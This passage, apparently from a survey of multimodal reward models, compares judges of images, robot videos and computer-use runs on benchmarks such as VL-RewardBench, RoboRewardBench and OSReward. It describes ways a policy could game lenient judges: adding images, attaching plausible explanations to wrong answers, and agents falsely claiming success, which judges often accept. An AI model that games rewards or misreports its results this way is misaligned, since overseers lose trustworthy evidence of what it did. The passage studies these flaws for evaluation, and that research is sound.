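The question about the mugs belongs here, and so does checking for hallucination. Suppose a policy writes two descriptions of the photo. One says that a mug has tipped over, and the other adds a spoon beside it that isn't in the photo. The reward model receives the photo, the request and both descriptions, and has to check the photo for each object they mention. A pairwise judge then picks one description, while a scorer gives each a number. If the judgments are sound, training on them makes the policy less likely to mention objects that aren't there.

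Li and colleagues took the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench from datasets that were labelled in different ways. People chose the preferred responses in RLHF-V, while the developers of POVID made the rejected descriptions by inserting errors into correct ones. Of the two trained critics that Li's team tested, the one that scored each response alone was 9.1 percentage points more accurate on hallucination than the one that compared pairs, but the pairwise critic did better on reasoning. Perhaps reading a second description does little to help check the first against a photo.

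All three definitions can accommodate this kind of judging, since none of them restricts the prompt to text.

A reward model can also score each step of a written argument about an image. Liu and colleagues write the reward for step i as R(p, τ₁ … τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ), where p is the problem and the τs are the steps so far. Suppose the problem is to count the upright mugs in a photo, and a policy writes that there are three mugs, that all three are upright, and that the answer is therefore three. If one mug is actually on its side, the first step should get a high score and the second a low one. The conclusion follows from the second step but has almost no chance of leading to the right final answer, so its score should depend on which of these the developer trained the model to predict. Liu and colleagues name VisualPRM and ViLPRM as models that extend step scoring to vision-language tasks. The functional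 definition covers such models if it allows a score for part of an answer, as Wu's taxonomy does.

### Generated images and video

In 2023, Xu and colleagues published ImageReward, a well-known reward model for image generation that they trained on pairs of images people had compared. It scores a generated image against its text prompt. Suppose a generator makes two images for the prompt "three mugs, one lying on its side", and only one includes a tipped mug. If that image scores 1.1 and the other 0.3, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69, that a person would prefer the image with the tipped mug.

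The construction-based definition covers a preference-trained scorer like this one. But the image is now in the output instead of the prompt, which changes how the judging can go wrong. If a bug removes the photo from the mug question, a judge can still choose between the written answers by how plausible they sound. A scorer that loses the generated images has only the prompt, which is the same for both candidates, so it can't tell them apart. Its shortcuts have to be visual, such as favouring saturated colours.

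Hu and colleagues found that ImageReward was 54.0% accurate on the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 50%. CLIPScore got 51.0%, a prompted Qwen3-VL-32B 64.1% and a prompted Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that several of the trained reward models learned from images made by older generators and do worse on images from newer ones. ImageReward did improve images in the RewardSDS experiments, so its low score here doesn't mean that it measures nothing.

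Judging is also harder when both images come from the same generator, as they usually do in training. Gemini 3 Pro's choices matched people's on 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%.

Image editing combines both kinds of input. If the instruction is to stand the fallen mug upright, the reward model needs the original photo as well as the edited one to check that the other two mugs haven't changed. With video, it also has to check that the objects stay the same from frame to frame.

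### A robot's recorded actions

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained VLMs to watch a video of a robot and rate how far it got with a task. The input is an instruction, such as placing a mug in a sink, and a video of the whole attempt, or episode. The output is a whole number from 1 to 5:

- 1: nothing relevant to the goal has changed
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change towards it
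- 3: there is good progress, but major requirements are unmet
- 4: only one minor requirement is missing
- 5: the final state meets every requirement

Most robot recordings show successes, because researchers collect them to train robots by imitation. Lee's team took up to 1,200 episodes from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and gave each one a 5. A model trained only on these could learn to answer 5 every time, so the team turned some of the successes into failures. One method kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot could become a partly successful attempt to put the pepper on a shelf, or a failed attempt to clean the pot. The other method cut the video short before the robot finished. A VLM then checked the new labels. The team also added recordings from RoboArena, where people had scored robots'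 real successes and failures.

This produced 45,072 training examples. The test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 human-checked examples of tasks that don't appear in the training data. Lee and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL to predict the ratings. They compared these with general models by measuring the average distance between the predicted and correct ratings.

| Model | Error, whole test set | Error, RoboArena only |
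|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, without the training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 1.607 | 1.443 |

If all five ratings were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. By that rough standard, the best models are useful but imprecise, and Qwen2.5-VL does worse than always answering 3. Errors also vary widely between robots. The larger RoboReward model had an error of 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, although its error on RoboArena barely changed.

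The team then used some of these models as rewards for a real robot arm, on two tasks that weren't in the training data. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Reward used in training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward worked as a reward, and on the drawer task its result was within two trials of the result with human rewards. The paper calls the drawer improvement with Gemini "minimal", which seems harsh for a rise of 35 points. The comparison with human rewards is imperfect, because the person gave only 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models rated progress. In the team's simulated tasks, learned progress ratings trained policies faster than learned success labels did.

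RoboReward is a difficult case for all three definitions. Its developers trained it on ratings of single episodes instead of preference pairs, and they don't describe a score head, so it fails the strict construction-based definition. RoboRewardBench compares a model's ratings with the correct ones, so the entry rule for benchmarks has to accept ratings as well as preferences between two responses.

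The functional definition needs a subtler change. It should cover models that judge either another model's outputs or a record of those outputs' effects. A robot's policy outputs movement commands, but the reward model receives only a video of the result. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the mug, the reward model can't determine whether the mug is standing. Similarly, some judges receive only screenshots of what an agent did on a computer. Judging effects is close to how the term began, since the network that Christiano's team trained for Atari games also judged what appeared on the screen.

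### How far the term now reaches

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, applied the term to nine tasks across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

| Output to be judged | What the policy received |
|---|---|
| Text | Text alone, or text with an image, a video or an audio clip |
| Image | Text alone, or text with an image to edit |
| Video | Text |
| Audio | Text |
| 3D object | Text |

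Their benchmark contains 3,725 pairs of outputs. Each pair comes with a written criterion, and three annotators decided which output met the criterion better or whether the two were tied. The judge receives 3D objects as pictures taken from several angles, so any VLM that accepts several images can attempt this task, but it will miss any fault the pictures don't show.

The team also trained two reward models, a scorer and a generative judge. With ties allowed, the better of the two reached 65.36%, slightly below the 66.54% of a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. General models did worst on generated audio, 3D objects and edited images. Fewer than 4% of the roughly 317,000 preference pairs in the training data concerned video, and the list of datasets includes none for audio or 3D. The term "omni-modal" therefore fits the inputs the models accept much better than the kinds of content they learned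 to judge.

The written criterion also affects the construction-based definition. The scorer receives it along with the outputs, so the same network can score one picture of the mugs higher when the criterion is realism and the other higher when it is warm lighting. Someone who has the weights but not the criterion can't tell which outputs the scorer rewarded. Trained scorers therefore lose part of their advantage over prompted judges, whose verdicts also depend on their instructions.

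*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shares its name with Jin's benchmark but presents a different test, which covers text, audio and visual input. Chan's team tested more than 20 models, including "modality-bridged" systems, which presumably convert one medium into another before judging. If so, a language model that reads a caption of a photo could count as a multimodal reward model without processing the photo. The functional definition would allow this if the captioning model counts as part of the judge. The team concludes that current omni models fall short as reward models, sometimes misperceiving the input, letting one medium dominate the verdict, or failing to combine information from several media.

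### Whether a model that accepts an image judges by it

Judges may well be worse at perception than at reasoning, but the VL-RewardBench figures can't establish it. Li and colleagues report error rates above 67% on pairs that test whether an object exists or what it is, compared with an average of 41.8% on reasoning pairs. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark used small VLMs to filter for hard existence and recognition pairs but didn't apply that filter to the reasoning pairs. The 67% also can't apply to every judge. GPT-4o misjudged about 336 of the 932 filtered pairs in total, while 67% of the 531 existence pairs alone would be 356.

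A judge can also respond to the presence of an image instead of its content. In the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, some answers include pictures that the policy drew or edited while working on the problem. Hu and colleagues looked at pairs in which only one answer contained an image. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the answer with the image was better, but only 38.9% of the time when the text-only answer was better, a gap of 49.3 points. The gap was 36.0 points for Qwen3-VL-30BA3B, 27.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for Gemini 3 Pro.

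The full results include larger gaps. GPT-4.1 was right in 82–93% of cases where the answer with an image was better, but in only 10–14% of cases where the text-only answer was better. It favoured the answer with an image almost regardless of which was better. A policy trained on these judgments would learn to add images whether or not they helped.

Another reason trained scorers can ignore images is that the text in their training data reveals the answers. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate scorer on each of three multimodal preference datasets. The scorers averaged 91.4% on test pairs from their own dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Scorers trained on the same data without the images were only 1.2 points less accurate on average on their own datasets. Removing the images at test time lowered the ordinary scorers' accuracy by 2.8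 points.

POVID was the extreme case. Its inserted errors often described things the question hadn't asked about, so a scorer could learn that irrelevant details mean a bad answer. In the earlier example, it could reject the description with the spoon without checking the image for one. A scorer that never saw an image got 99.5% on this dataset, and the ordinary scorer got 100%. On some pairs from outside the dataset, though, the ordinary scorer did slightly worse than chance.

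The team also split the pairs from other datasets by whether the text-only scorer judged them correctly. The ordinary scorers were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only scorer got wrong, so they were relying on much the same clues. Giving more weight in training to pairs where the text misleads raised accuracy on other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. These findings suggest that some multimodal test pairs may be easy to judge from the text, which would be another reason why text-only preferences produced such a good VLM scorer in the BaseReward experiments.

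Removing the image is a crude test, because a judge may react to the missing picture itself. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, edited the image instead. They began with written reasoning that contained one false claim about a picture, such as the height of a bar in a chart. They then changed the picture so that the claim became true. A judge that uses the picture should change its verdict. To allow for unstable verdicts, they also re-encoded the original picture without changing its content:

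grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-encoding

The average scores of nine judges ranged from −0.01 for Llama-3.2-Vision to 0.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A low score could mean that the judge ignores the picture or that it misses the edit, so the researchers also checked whether each judge, when shown the unedited picture, scored correct reasoning above the version with the false claim. Judges did so more than half the time in 27 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset, which suggests that most of them do use the image. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits to details that it could read in the original picture.

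The edit test can be misleading on its own. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the false claim every time but never changed its verdict after an edit. The researchers later found that their cut-off between accepting and rejecting had hidden changes in judges' underlying scores on this dataset. The samples are small, with about 100 items in each of the larger datasets, and most of the judges are previous-generation models.

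The four closed judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the picture was blank and 57% when it was replaced with an unrelated one. Four open general-purpose judges changed 24% with a blank picture and 41% with an unrelated one. A large change in verdicts when the picture is blank therefore isn't good evidence that a judge's verdicts depend on what pictures show.

A judge model that takes the image as input can still give more weight to the text. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges the same images, questions and answers with and without an explanation of the answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation and 28.6% when step-by-step reasoning was attached. The share of correct answers they rejected also fell, from 23.3% to 11.7%.

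Cai's team used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to accept answers. If z converts a rate into units of the standard normal distribution, then

ability = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

strictness = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

With the average rates above, ability rises from 0.54 to 0.63 and strictness falls from −0.46 to −0.88. The judges became more lenient without clearly becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In GRPO, a shift that raises every answer's reward equally would cancel out. The leniency would do harm if only some answers came with explanations, because the policy could then gain more by justifying a wrong answer than by looking at the image again. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, rejecting slightly more wrong answers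 when they saw explanations.

Better prompts help a little. *MJ1* (2026) presents a judge that first describes each image, then lists the claims in each response and checks them against its descriptions. This order alone raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 by 3.8 points for image editing and 1.7 points for reasoning. Judges can also give images too much weight. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports that irrelevant images affect judges' verdicts on text, even though the guidelines require judges to disregard those images.

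### Whether a definition should require competence

A model can thus accept a photo and return a usable reward even though the photo barely affects the result. There is a case for not calling it a multimodal reward model, because anyone who reads that a developer used one will assume that it checked answers against the images. A scorer that gets 100% on its own dataset by spotting irrelevant details doesn't do that, and the name hides the problem.

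But a required level of accuracy would be hard to set, partly because benchmarks differ in difficulty. ImageReward would also stop counting as a reward model as image generators improved, even though it had not changed. The larger RoboReward model might count as a reward model for one robot but not for another. And when the robot arm trained with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 hardly improved at moving the monkey, nobody could attribute this to a bad reward model, because an inaccurate model would not count as one, even though Gemini's ratings trained the policy.

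A weaker condition seems better. A system should count as a reward model for images only if changing what the image shows, while keeping the text the same, can change its verdict. The functional definition already excludes a random number generator for a similar reason, since its numbers don't depend on the answer. GPT-4o with a bug that removes the photo would still be a reward model for written answers, but not for images. Testers should change the picture's content instead of blanking it, and they shouldn't disqualify a judge for missing one small edit.

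This condition guarantees very little. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that a judge that is always wrong about the image can still get a perfect grounding score. Among their judges, VisualPRM had a much higher average grounding score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.57 against 0.20). But when choosing among several candidates about charts, VisualPRM picked one that contradicted the chart 42% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude. Developers therefore still need to measure competence separately, on the kind of output they plan to reward. For a robot, that means recordings of the same robot doing similar tasks, and for an image generator, pairs of its own images.

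## Whether closed and open vision-language models both qualify

None of the three definitions mentions whether a model's weights are public. Applying them to a prompted VLM gives nearly the same answers whether the model is closed or open.

| Definition | Closed VLM, such as GPT-4o | Open VLM, such as Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Construction-based | No, and outsiders can't change that | No, until someone adds a score head and trains it on preferences |
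| Functional | Yes, once someone sets it up to supply feedback | Yes, on the same condition |
| Benchmark entry rule | Yes, as a candidate | Yes, as a candidate |

The difference in the first row concerns what outsiders can do with the model later. Anyone can download Qwen3-VL and turn it into a trained scorer, but only OpenAI could do this to GPT-4o. Whether a model is closed depends only on who has access to it, so a trained scorer can be closed too. For example, OpenAI kept the weights of InstructGPT's reward model.

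### What access to the weights allows

Some ways of getting a verdict from a model, such as VQAScore, need token probabilities, which are always available from open models but not always from closed ones. Hu and colleagues calculated VQAScore with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and got 58.3% on the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. When they prompted the same model to compare the two images and write a verdict, it got 50.4%, which is about chance. The probabilities may not explain the whole gap, because VQAScore also asks a simpler question about one image at a time. Voting is a weak substitute for probabilities, since taking nine written verdicts instead of one raised the accuracy of GPT and Gemini models by only about a point.

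Open weights also let a developer compute gradients, which show how each pixel of a generated image would have to change to raise the score, and use them to train the image generator. A closed model returns only a score or a choice, so the generator has to learn by trial and error, which is usually slower. Closed models can still supply rewards, because PPO, GRPO and DPO don't need the scorer's gradients.

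Further training can raise a model's scores substantially. EditReward, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained on human preferences, scored 67.2% on single-image edits in Hu's tests, compared with 57.8% for the original model with a prompt. UnifiedReward, built on the same model, scored 9.4 points higher than the original on text-to-image pairs but only 1.4 points higher on reasoning. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, as AWS does with Nova, but the provider chooses which methods to offer.

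An open model also stays the same as long as someone keeps a copy, whereas the provider of a closed model decides how long each version remains available. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic can end the agreement with 30 days' notice and change its prices with at most 30 days' notice. It can also suspend access for several reasons, including a legal change that would make the service much more expensive to provide. A long training project that uses a closed model could therefore lose access to the model that scores its outputs before training is finished.

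Even the same version of a model can give different verdicts. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs as judges of agents that operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. When they ran the same judge twice on the same input with moderate random sampling, 6–9% of its verdicts changed. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but a policy is trained on the individual verdicts.

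In the same study, the closed judges cost dozens of times as much as the open one. Judging all 1,019 runs in the benchmark cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8, $45 with GPT-5.5 and $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B, an open judge that Sun's team trained. A modest reinforcement learning run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each task needs 51,200 verdicts, which the paper estimates would cost about $4,000, $2,300 and $68 respectively. At $100 for 1,019 runs, the first figure should be nearer $5,000. The $68 is an estimate at API prices, and a laboratory that runs the model itself pays for computing time instead.

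### What the providers' terms allow

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all restrict the use of their services to build rival models. Anthropic gives customers ownership of their outputs but forbids them to use its services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", without its express approval. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit using the services to develop models that compete with them, or trying to extract or replicate the underlying models. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, "except for a Permitted Exception". Its consumer terms also ban automated extraction of outputs, so a researcher may not use a script to collect verdicts from ChatGPT instead of using the API.

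The exception could matter for trained scorers, because OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) allowed customers to use outputs to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data". A scorer trained on GPT-4o's verdicts separates better answers from worse ones, so it arguably fits that description. A chatbot trained with that scorer fits it much less well. The current agreement may define the exception differently, so it is worth checking before relying on it.

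How the clauses apply also depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. A shop that asks a closed VLM which of two finished chatbots describes its products better isn't training anything, but a company that uses the verdicts as rewards for its own general chatbot is doing what the clauses seem designed to prevent. Training a robot policy with them is harder to classify, and the answer may differ between providers, since Google offers its own robotics model.

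Open models' licences may also contain restrictions. For both closed and open models, the terms determine who may use a VLM as a reward model, but they don't affect whether it is one. A verdict passed to GRPO in breach of contract changes the policy being trained just as a permitted one would.

### An early comparison of all three types

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-BENCH*, tested 21 judges of generated images in July 2024. Six were small scorers, most of them built on CLIP or similar models, 11 were open VLMs and four were closed VLMs. Each test pair consists of a prompt, a better image and a worse one, and covers one of three areas:

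- Alignment: whether the image shows the right objects, attributes, actions, positions and numbers. An open VLM selected pairs from three public datasets, and people checked them.
- Safety: whether the judge prefers the harmless image. For toxic content, GPT-3.5 removed the one or two worst words from a prompt, and an image generator produced one image from each version. For sexual content, the team covered the offending parts of existing images.
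- Quality: whether the judge notices defects. The team distorted hands, faces and limbs, or added blur.

In a fourth area, bias, no image is better than the others. The judge is given images of people of different ages, races and genders and rates how likely each person is to have a certain occupation or education. An unbiased judge should give them similar scores, but a judge that gave every image the same score would also pass.

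The scorers and eight of the open VLMs rated one image at a time, and a small difference between two ratings counted as a tie. The closed VLMs and the other three open ones received both images and wrote an analysis before choosing. The paper reports accuracy both with ties counted as errors and with ties left out.

Chen's team next tested whether the judges could supply useful feedback. They used DPO to fine-tune six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, each on a different judge's preferences. Four of these six judges were closed models: GPT-4o, GPT-4V, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus. People then ranked the six copies' images for 100 prompts in each area, with 1 as the best rank.

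| Judge | Type | Alignment accuracy (ties wrong / left out) | Safety accuracy (ties wrong / left out) | Average human rank: alignment | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed VLM | 61.5 / 62.5 | 35.3 / 100.0 | 2.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4V | Closed VLM | 66.1 / 67.0 | 26.5 / 97.6 | 2.68 | 1.94 | 2.57 |
| Gemini Ultra | Closed VLM | 67.2 / 69.0 | 13.1 / 95.1 | 2.54 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
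| Claude 3 Opus | Closed VLM | 57.1 / 55.9 | 13.4 / 78.9 | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | Open VLM | 55.3 / 67.6 | 6.3 / 60.0 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |
| HPS v2.1 | Open scorer | 47.3 / 70.1 | 18.8 / 41.3 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.21 |

Chen, Du and colleagues conclude that closed VLMs generally give better feedback and that GPT-4o is the best judge on average. On safety, that conclusion depends heavily on how ties, where a judge chooses neither image, are counted. GPT-4o was right every time it chose an image, but it chose one in only about 35% of pairs. With ties counted as errors, BLIP-v2, a small scorer, had the best safety score of all 21 judges, at 44.0%. Leaving ties out makes sense for a developer who is collecting preference pairs and can discard the undecided ones, but less sense for an application that has to show one of two images.

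The accuracy figures also contain some errors. Counting ties as mistakes can only lower a score, but Claude 3 Opus has a higher alignment score when ties count as mistakes than when they are left out. The difference is larger for Qwen-VL-Chat, an open VLM (52.1% against 31.6%). The 52.1% is the average over both orders of the images, and the 31.6% is close to the result for one order alone, so the paper may have mixed the two.

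In the human rankings, HPS, the small open scorer, came first on alignment, Gemini Ultra first on safety and GPT-4o first on bias. Many of the gaps are small. Ranks from 1 to 6 average 3.5 when there are no ties, but the alignment ranks average 2.6, so people must often have given several images the same rank. The comparison leaves out the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it can show that one judge's feedback worked better than another's, but not that any of it improved the images.

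Under the functional definition, though, closed VLMs have already served as reward models, because developers used them in this experiment to train a policy. The team also tested closed judges with DDPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for image generators, in place of DPO. The copy trained on GPT-4o's feedback did about as well as it had with DPO (an average rank of 2.28 against 2.20), while the one trained on Claude 3 Opus's feedback did worse (5.17 against 3.00).

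The open VLMs of 2024 were also much more sensitive to the prompt. InternVL-Chat was right in 75.8% of alignment pairs when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Across rating scales, its accuracy ranged from 18.9% to 75.8%, while GPT-4o's stayed between 56.3% and 63.9%. With judges like InternVL-Chat, the instructions and the parsing rule can matter more than the choice of model.

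### The standings in 2026

GPT-4o had lost its lead by January 2026, when Hu and colleagues published Multimodal RewardBench 2. Several closed models and two open ones averaged higher than GPT-4o on that benchmark.

| Judge | Access | Text-to-image | Reasoning | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 74.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 70.5% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
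| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 70.5% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Open | 64.1% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 65.8% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Open | 62.0% | 55.9% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 60.3% | 51.9% | 59.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored between 74% and 80% on each task, and people scored above 90%. Hu's team concludes that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest multimodal models. Qwen3-VL-32B's 4.9-point lead over GPT-4o may be slightly too large, because GPT-4o helped filter out the easy pairs and the Qwen3-VL models did not. The gap between the best closed and open models is about 6 points for responses that mix text and images but 22 points for reasoning. Qwen3-VL-32B also did better than older specialised judges, such as VQAScore and ImageReward, on text-to-image pairs.

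*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) presents VL-MDR, a scorer built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and compares it with other judges on three benchmarks of written answers about images and videos.

| Judge | Type | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-MDR | 7B scorer | 73.1% | 69.0% | 85.3% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 7B scorer, open | 73.0% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
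| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed VLM | 66.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | Closed VLM | 65.8% | 70.8% | 58.2% |

Skywork-VL-Reward beats GPT-4o by about 7 points on VL-RewardBench and trails it by about 5 on Multimodal RewardBench. The content of the benchmarks explains much of this. Skywork is well ahead on hallucination, the largest category in VL-RewardBench (79.8% against 67.6%), but GPT-4o is ahead on reasoning (70.5% against 60.9%). On the knowledge questions in Multimodal RewardBench, GPT-4o scores 72.0% and Skywork only 54.3%. A small model can apparently learn from preference data to catch hallucinated objects, but this training doesn't give it the facts that a larger model knows.

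The closed models in this comparison were also more than a year old when it was published. The comparison shows that training can make a small open model better than GPT-4o at judging answers about images, but it doesn't show that open scorers now match GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

VL-MDR is a good example of what developers can do only with access to a model's internals. It has three small heads instead of one. The first uses the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which of 21 dimensions matter, such as object counting or geometry, and keeps the top three. The second gives the answer a score on each dimension, and the third gives each selected dimension a weight. The reward is

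R(x, y) = α₁σ(s₁) + α₂σ(s₂) + α₃σ(s₃)

where the weights α add up to 1 and σ squeezes each score s into the range from 0 to 1. For the question about the mugs, the model might select counting, attributes and location, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the correct answer gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on these, its reward is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.83. A developer can see that most of the reward came from counting, which a single score wouldn't reveal.

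The training data came from seven existing datasets. Three open VLMs labelled the relevant dimensions and compared the answers. The team kept only the pairs on which the three models agreed with each other and with the original preference, about 321,000 of 414,000. In a smaller experiment with 200,000 pairs, the full design scored 70.8% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 64.6% for an ordinary single-score head. A version with 21 dimensions but no labels for them scored 68.7%, so the labels account for only part of the improvement.

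The extra heads add little running time. Running VL-RewardBench on one GPU took 0.218 hours with VL-MDR, about the same as with Skywork, and 0.518 hours with UnifiedReward-Think, an open judge of the same size that writes out its reasoning. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM with DPO. Training on preference pairs chosen with VL-MDR raised the VLM's WildVision score from 54.9 to 68.3, and training on pairs chosen with Skywork raised it to 68.2.

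### Judging computer use

OSReward (July 2026) covers newer models and a harder kind of judging. Sun's team had agents carry out tasks on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows, in runs of up to 100 steps. Three annotators read every screenshot, thought and action in a run and decided whether the agent had completed the task, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents completed the task in 43% of the 1,019 runs.

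The team then tested 27 closed and open VLMs as judges. Each judge received the last five screenshots along with the agent's written thoughts and actions, and decided whether the run had succeeded. A judge can err by either accepting a failed run or rejecting a successful one.

| Judge | Access | Correct | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs accepted, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
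| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | Open | 86.1% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 42.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 85.9% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 57.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 84.5% | 12.8% | 19.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Open | 74.0% | 45.1% | 0.9% | 97.5% |

Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by about three to one. Some closed models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, were too strict, but most judges, closed and open, were too lenient. Wrong acceptances are the more harmful error for a reward model. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 runs and the rates in the table apply. Claude Opus 4.8 would accept about 9 successes and 10 failures, so roughly half of the rewarded runs would be failures. Qwen3-VL-235B would accept about 10 successes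 and 41 failures, so about four in five of the rewarded runs would be failures.

The hard set has 284 runs, 70% of them failures, and annotators had disagreed about many of the runs. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time. A judge that rejected every run would be right about as often, but Claude recognised 70% of the successes as well as 70% of the failures. The best general open model scored 58.5%. Many failed runs end with the agent claiming success, and judges tend to accept that claim. The judges were given screenshots but relied mostly on the text. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5–7%.

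Sun's team trained OS-Shepherd to correct this. They had several strong judges assess many new runs and kept only the runs on which almost all the judges agreed. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate the judges' written reasoning on nearly 100,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning that focused on failures that looked like successes. On the hard set, training reduced the share of failed runs that the model accepted from 85.9% to 42.4%. The trained model also rejected more successful runs, so it became stricter as well as more accurate. A version with 35 billion parameters did only slightly better. Anyone who copies this method with closed judges has to consider the restrictions on training competing models.

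The agents in the benchmark ran on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models, so some judges assessed runs by their own model families. This could have affected the results by making those judges more or less lenient.

### Whether a changeable API model is a reward model

One could argue that a reward model has to be a fixed function, since the notation R(x, y) suggests that the same prompt and answer should always get the same reward. If a provider replaces the model behind an API during a training run, the policy is optimized for one target at first and another later. Nobody outside the company can repeat the judging afterwards, and an auditor who asks for the reward model can learn little more than the product's name. On this view, a closed VLM can be useful for evaluating a policy's answers, but it isn't a reward model.

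The strict view would exclude too much. It would rule out MetaRM, which Wang and colleagues kept updating during training. It would also rule out an open judge whose verdicts vary because of random sampling, and a trained scorer whose developer has lost or deleted the weights. Whether a model qualified would also depend on who had access to it. Google can store a version of Gemini and run it again, so the same model with the same instructions would be a reward model inside Google but not outside it.

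A closed model still seems to qualify as a reward model even if its verdicts can't be reproduced, because the policy learns from them either way. The lack of reproducibility is a serious defect, though, and a good reason to prefer an open model when the two judge about equally well.

The strict view is right that when a provider changes the model behind a product name, the developer has a different reward model, even if the prompt and the parsing rule stay the same. A useful record would therefore include the model version, the dates, the full requests and every verdict. Even after the provider had retired the model, an auditor could use this record to check which answers earned rewards. To find out how the model would have judged other answers, the auditor would need to run the same version again. This is possible with a saved copy of an open model, but with a closed model it depends on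 the provider.

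## Whether a good benchmark score shows a good training reward

A developer choosing a reward model will probably start with a benchmark table. If a system counts as a reward model because it has been entered in a benchmark, then accuracy is the obvious measure of its quality. Under the functional definition, a reward model is good if its feedback improves the policy. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and much of the evidence that the two agree comes from experiments without policy training.

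### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5. Suppose scorers A and B both get 80% of a benchmark's pairs right. A developer wants to use one to improve a policy that answers the question about the mugs correctly ("two") half the time and wrongly ("three") the other half.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
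|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Score for "two" | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Score for "three" | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Correct with best-of-2 | 75% | 75% |
| Correct after ideal training | 88% | 51% |

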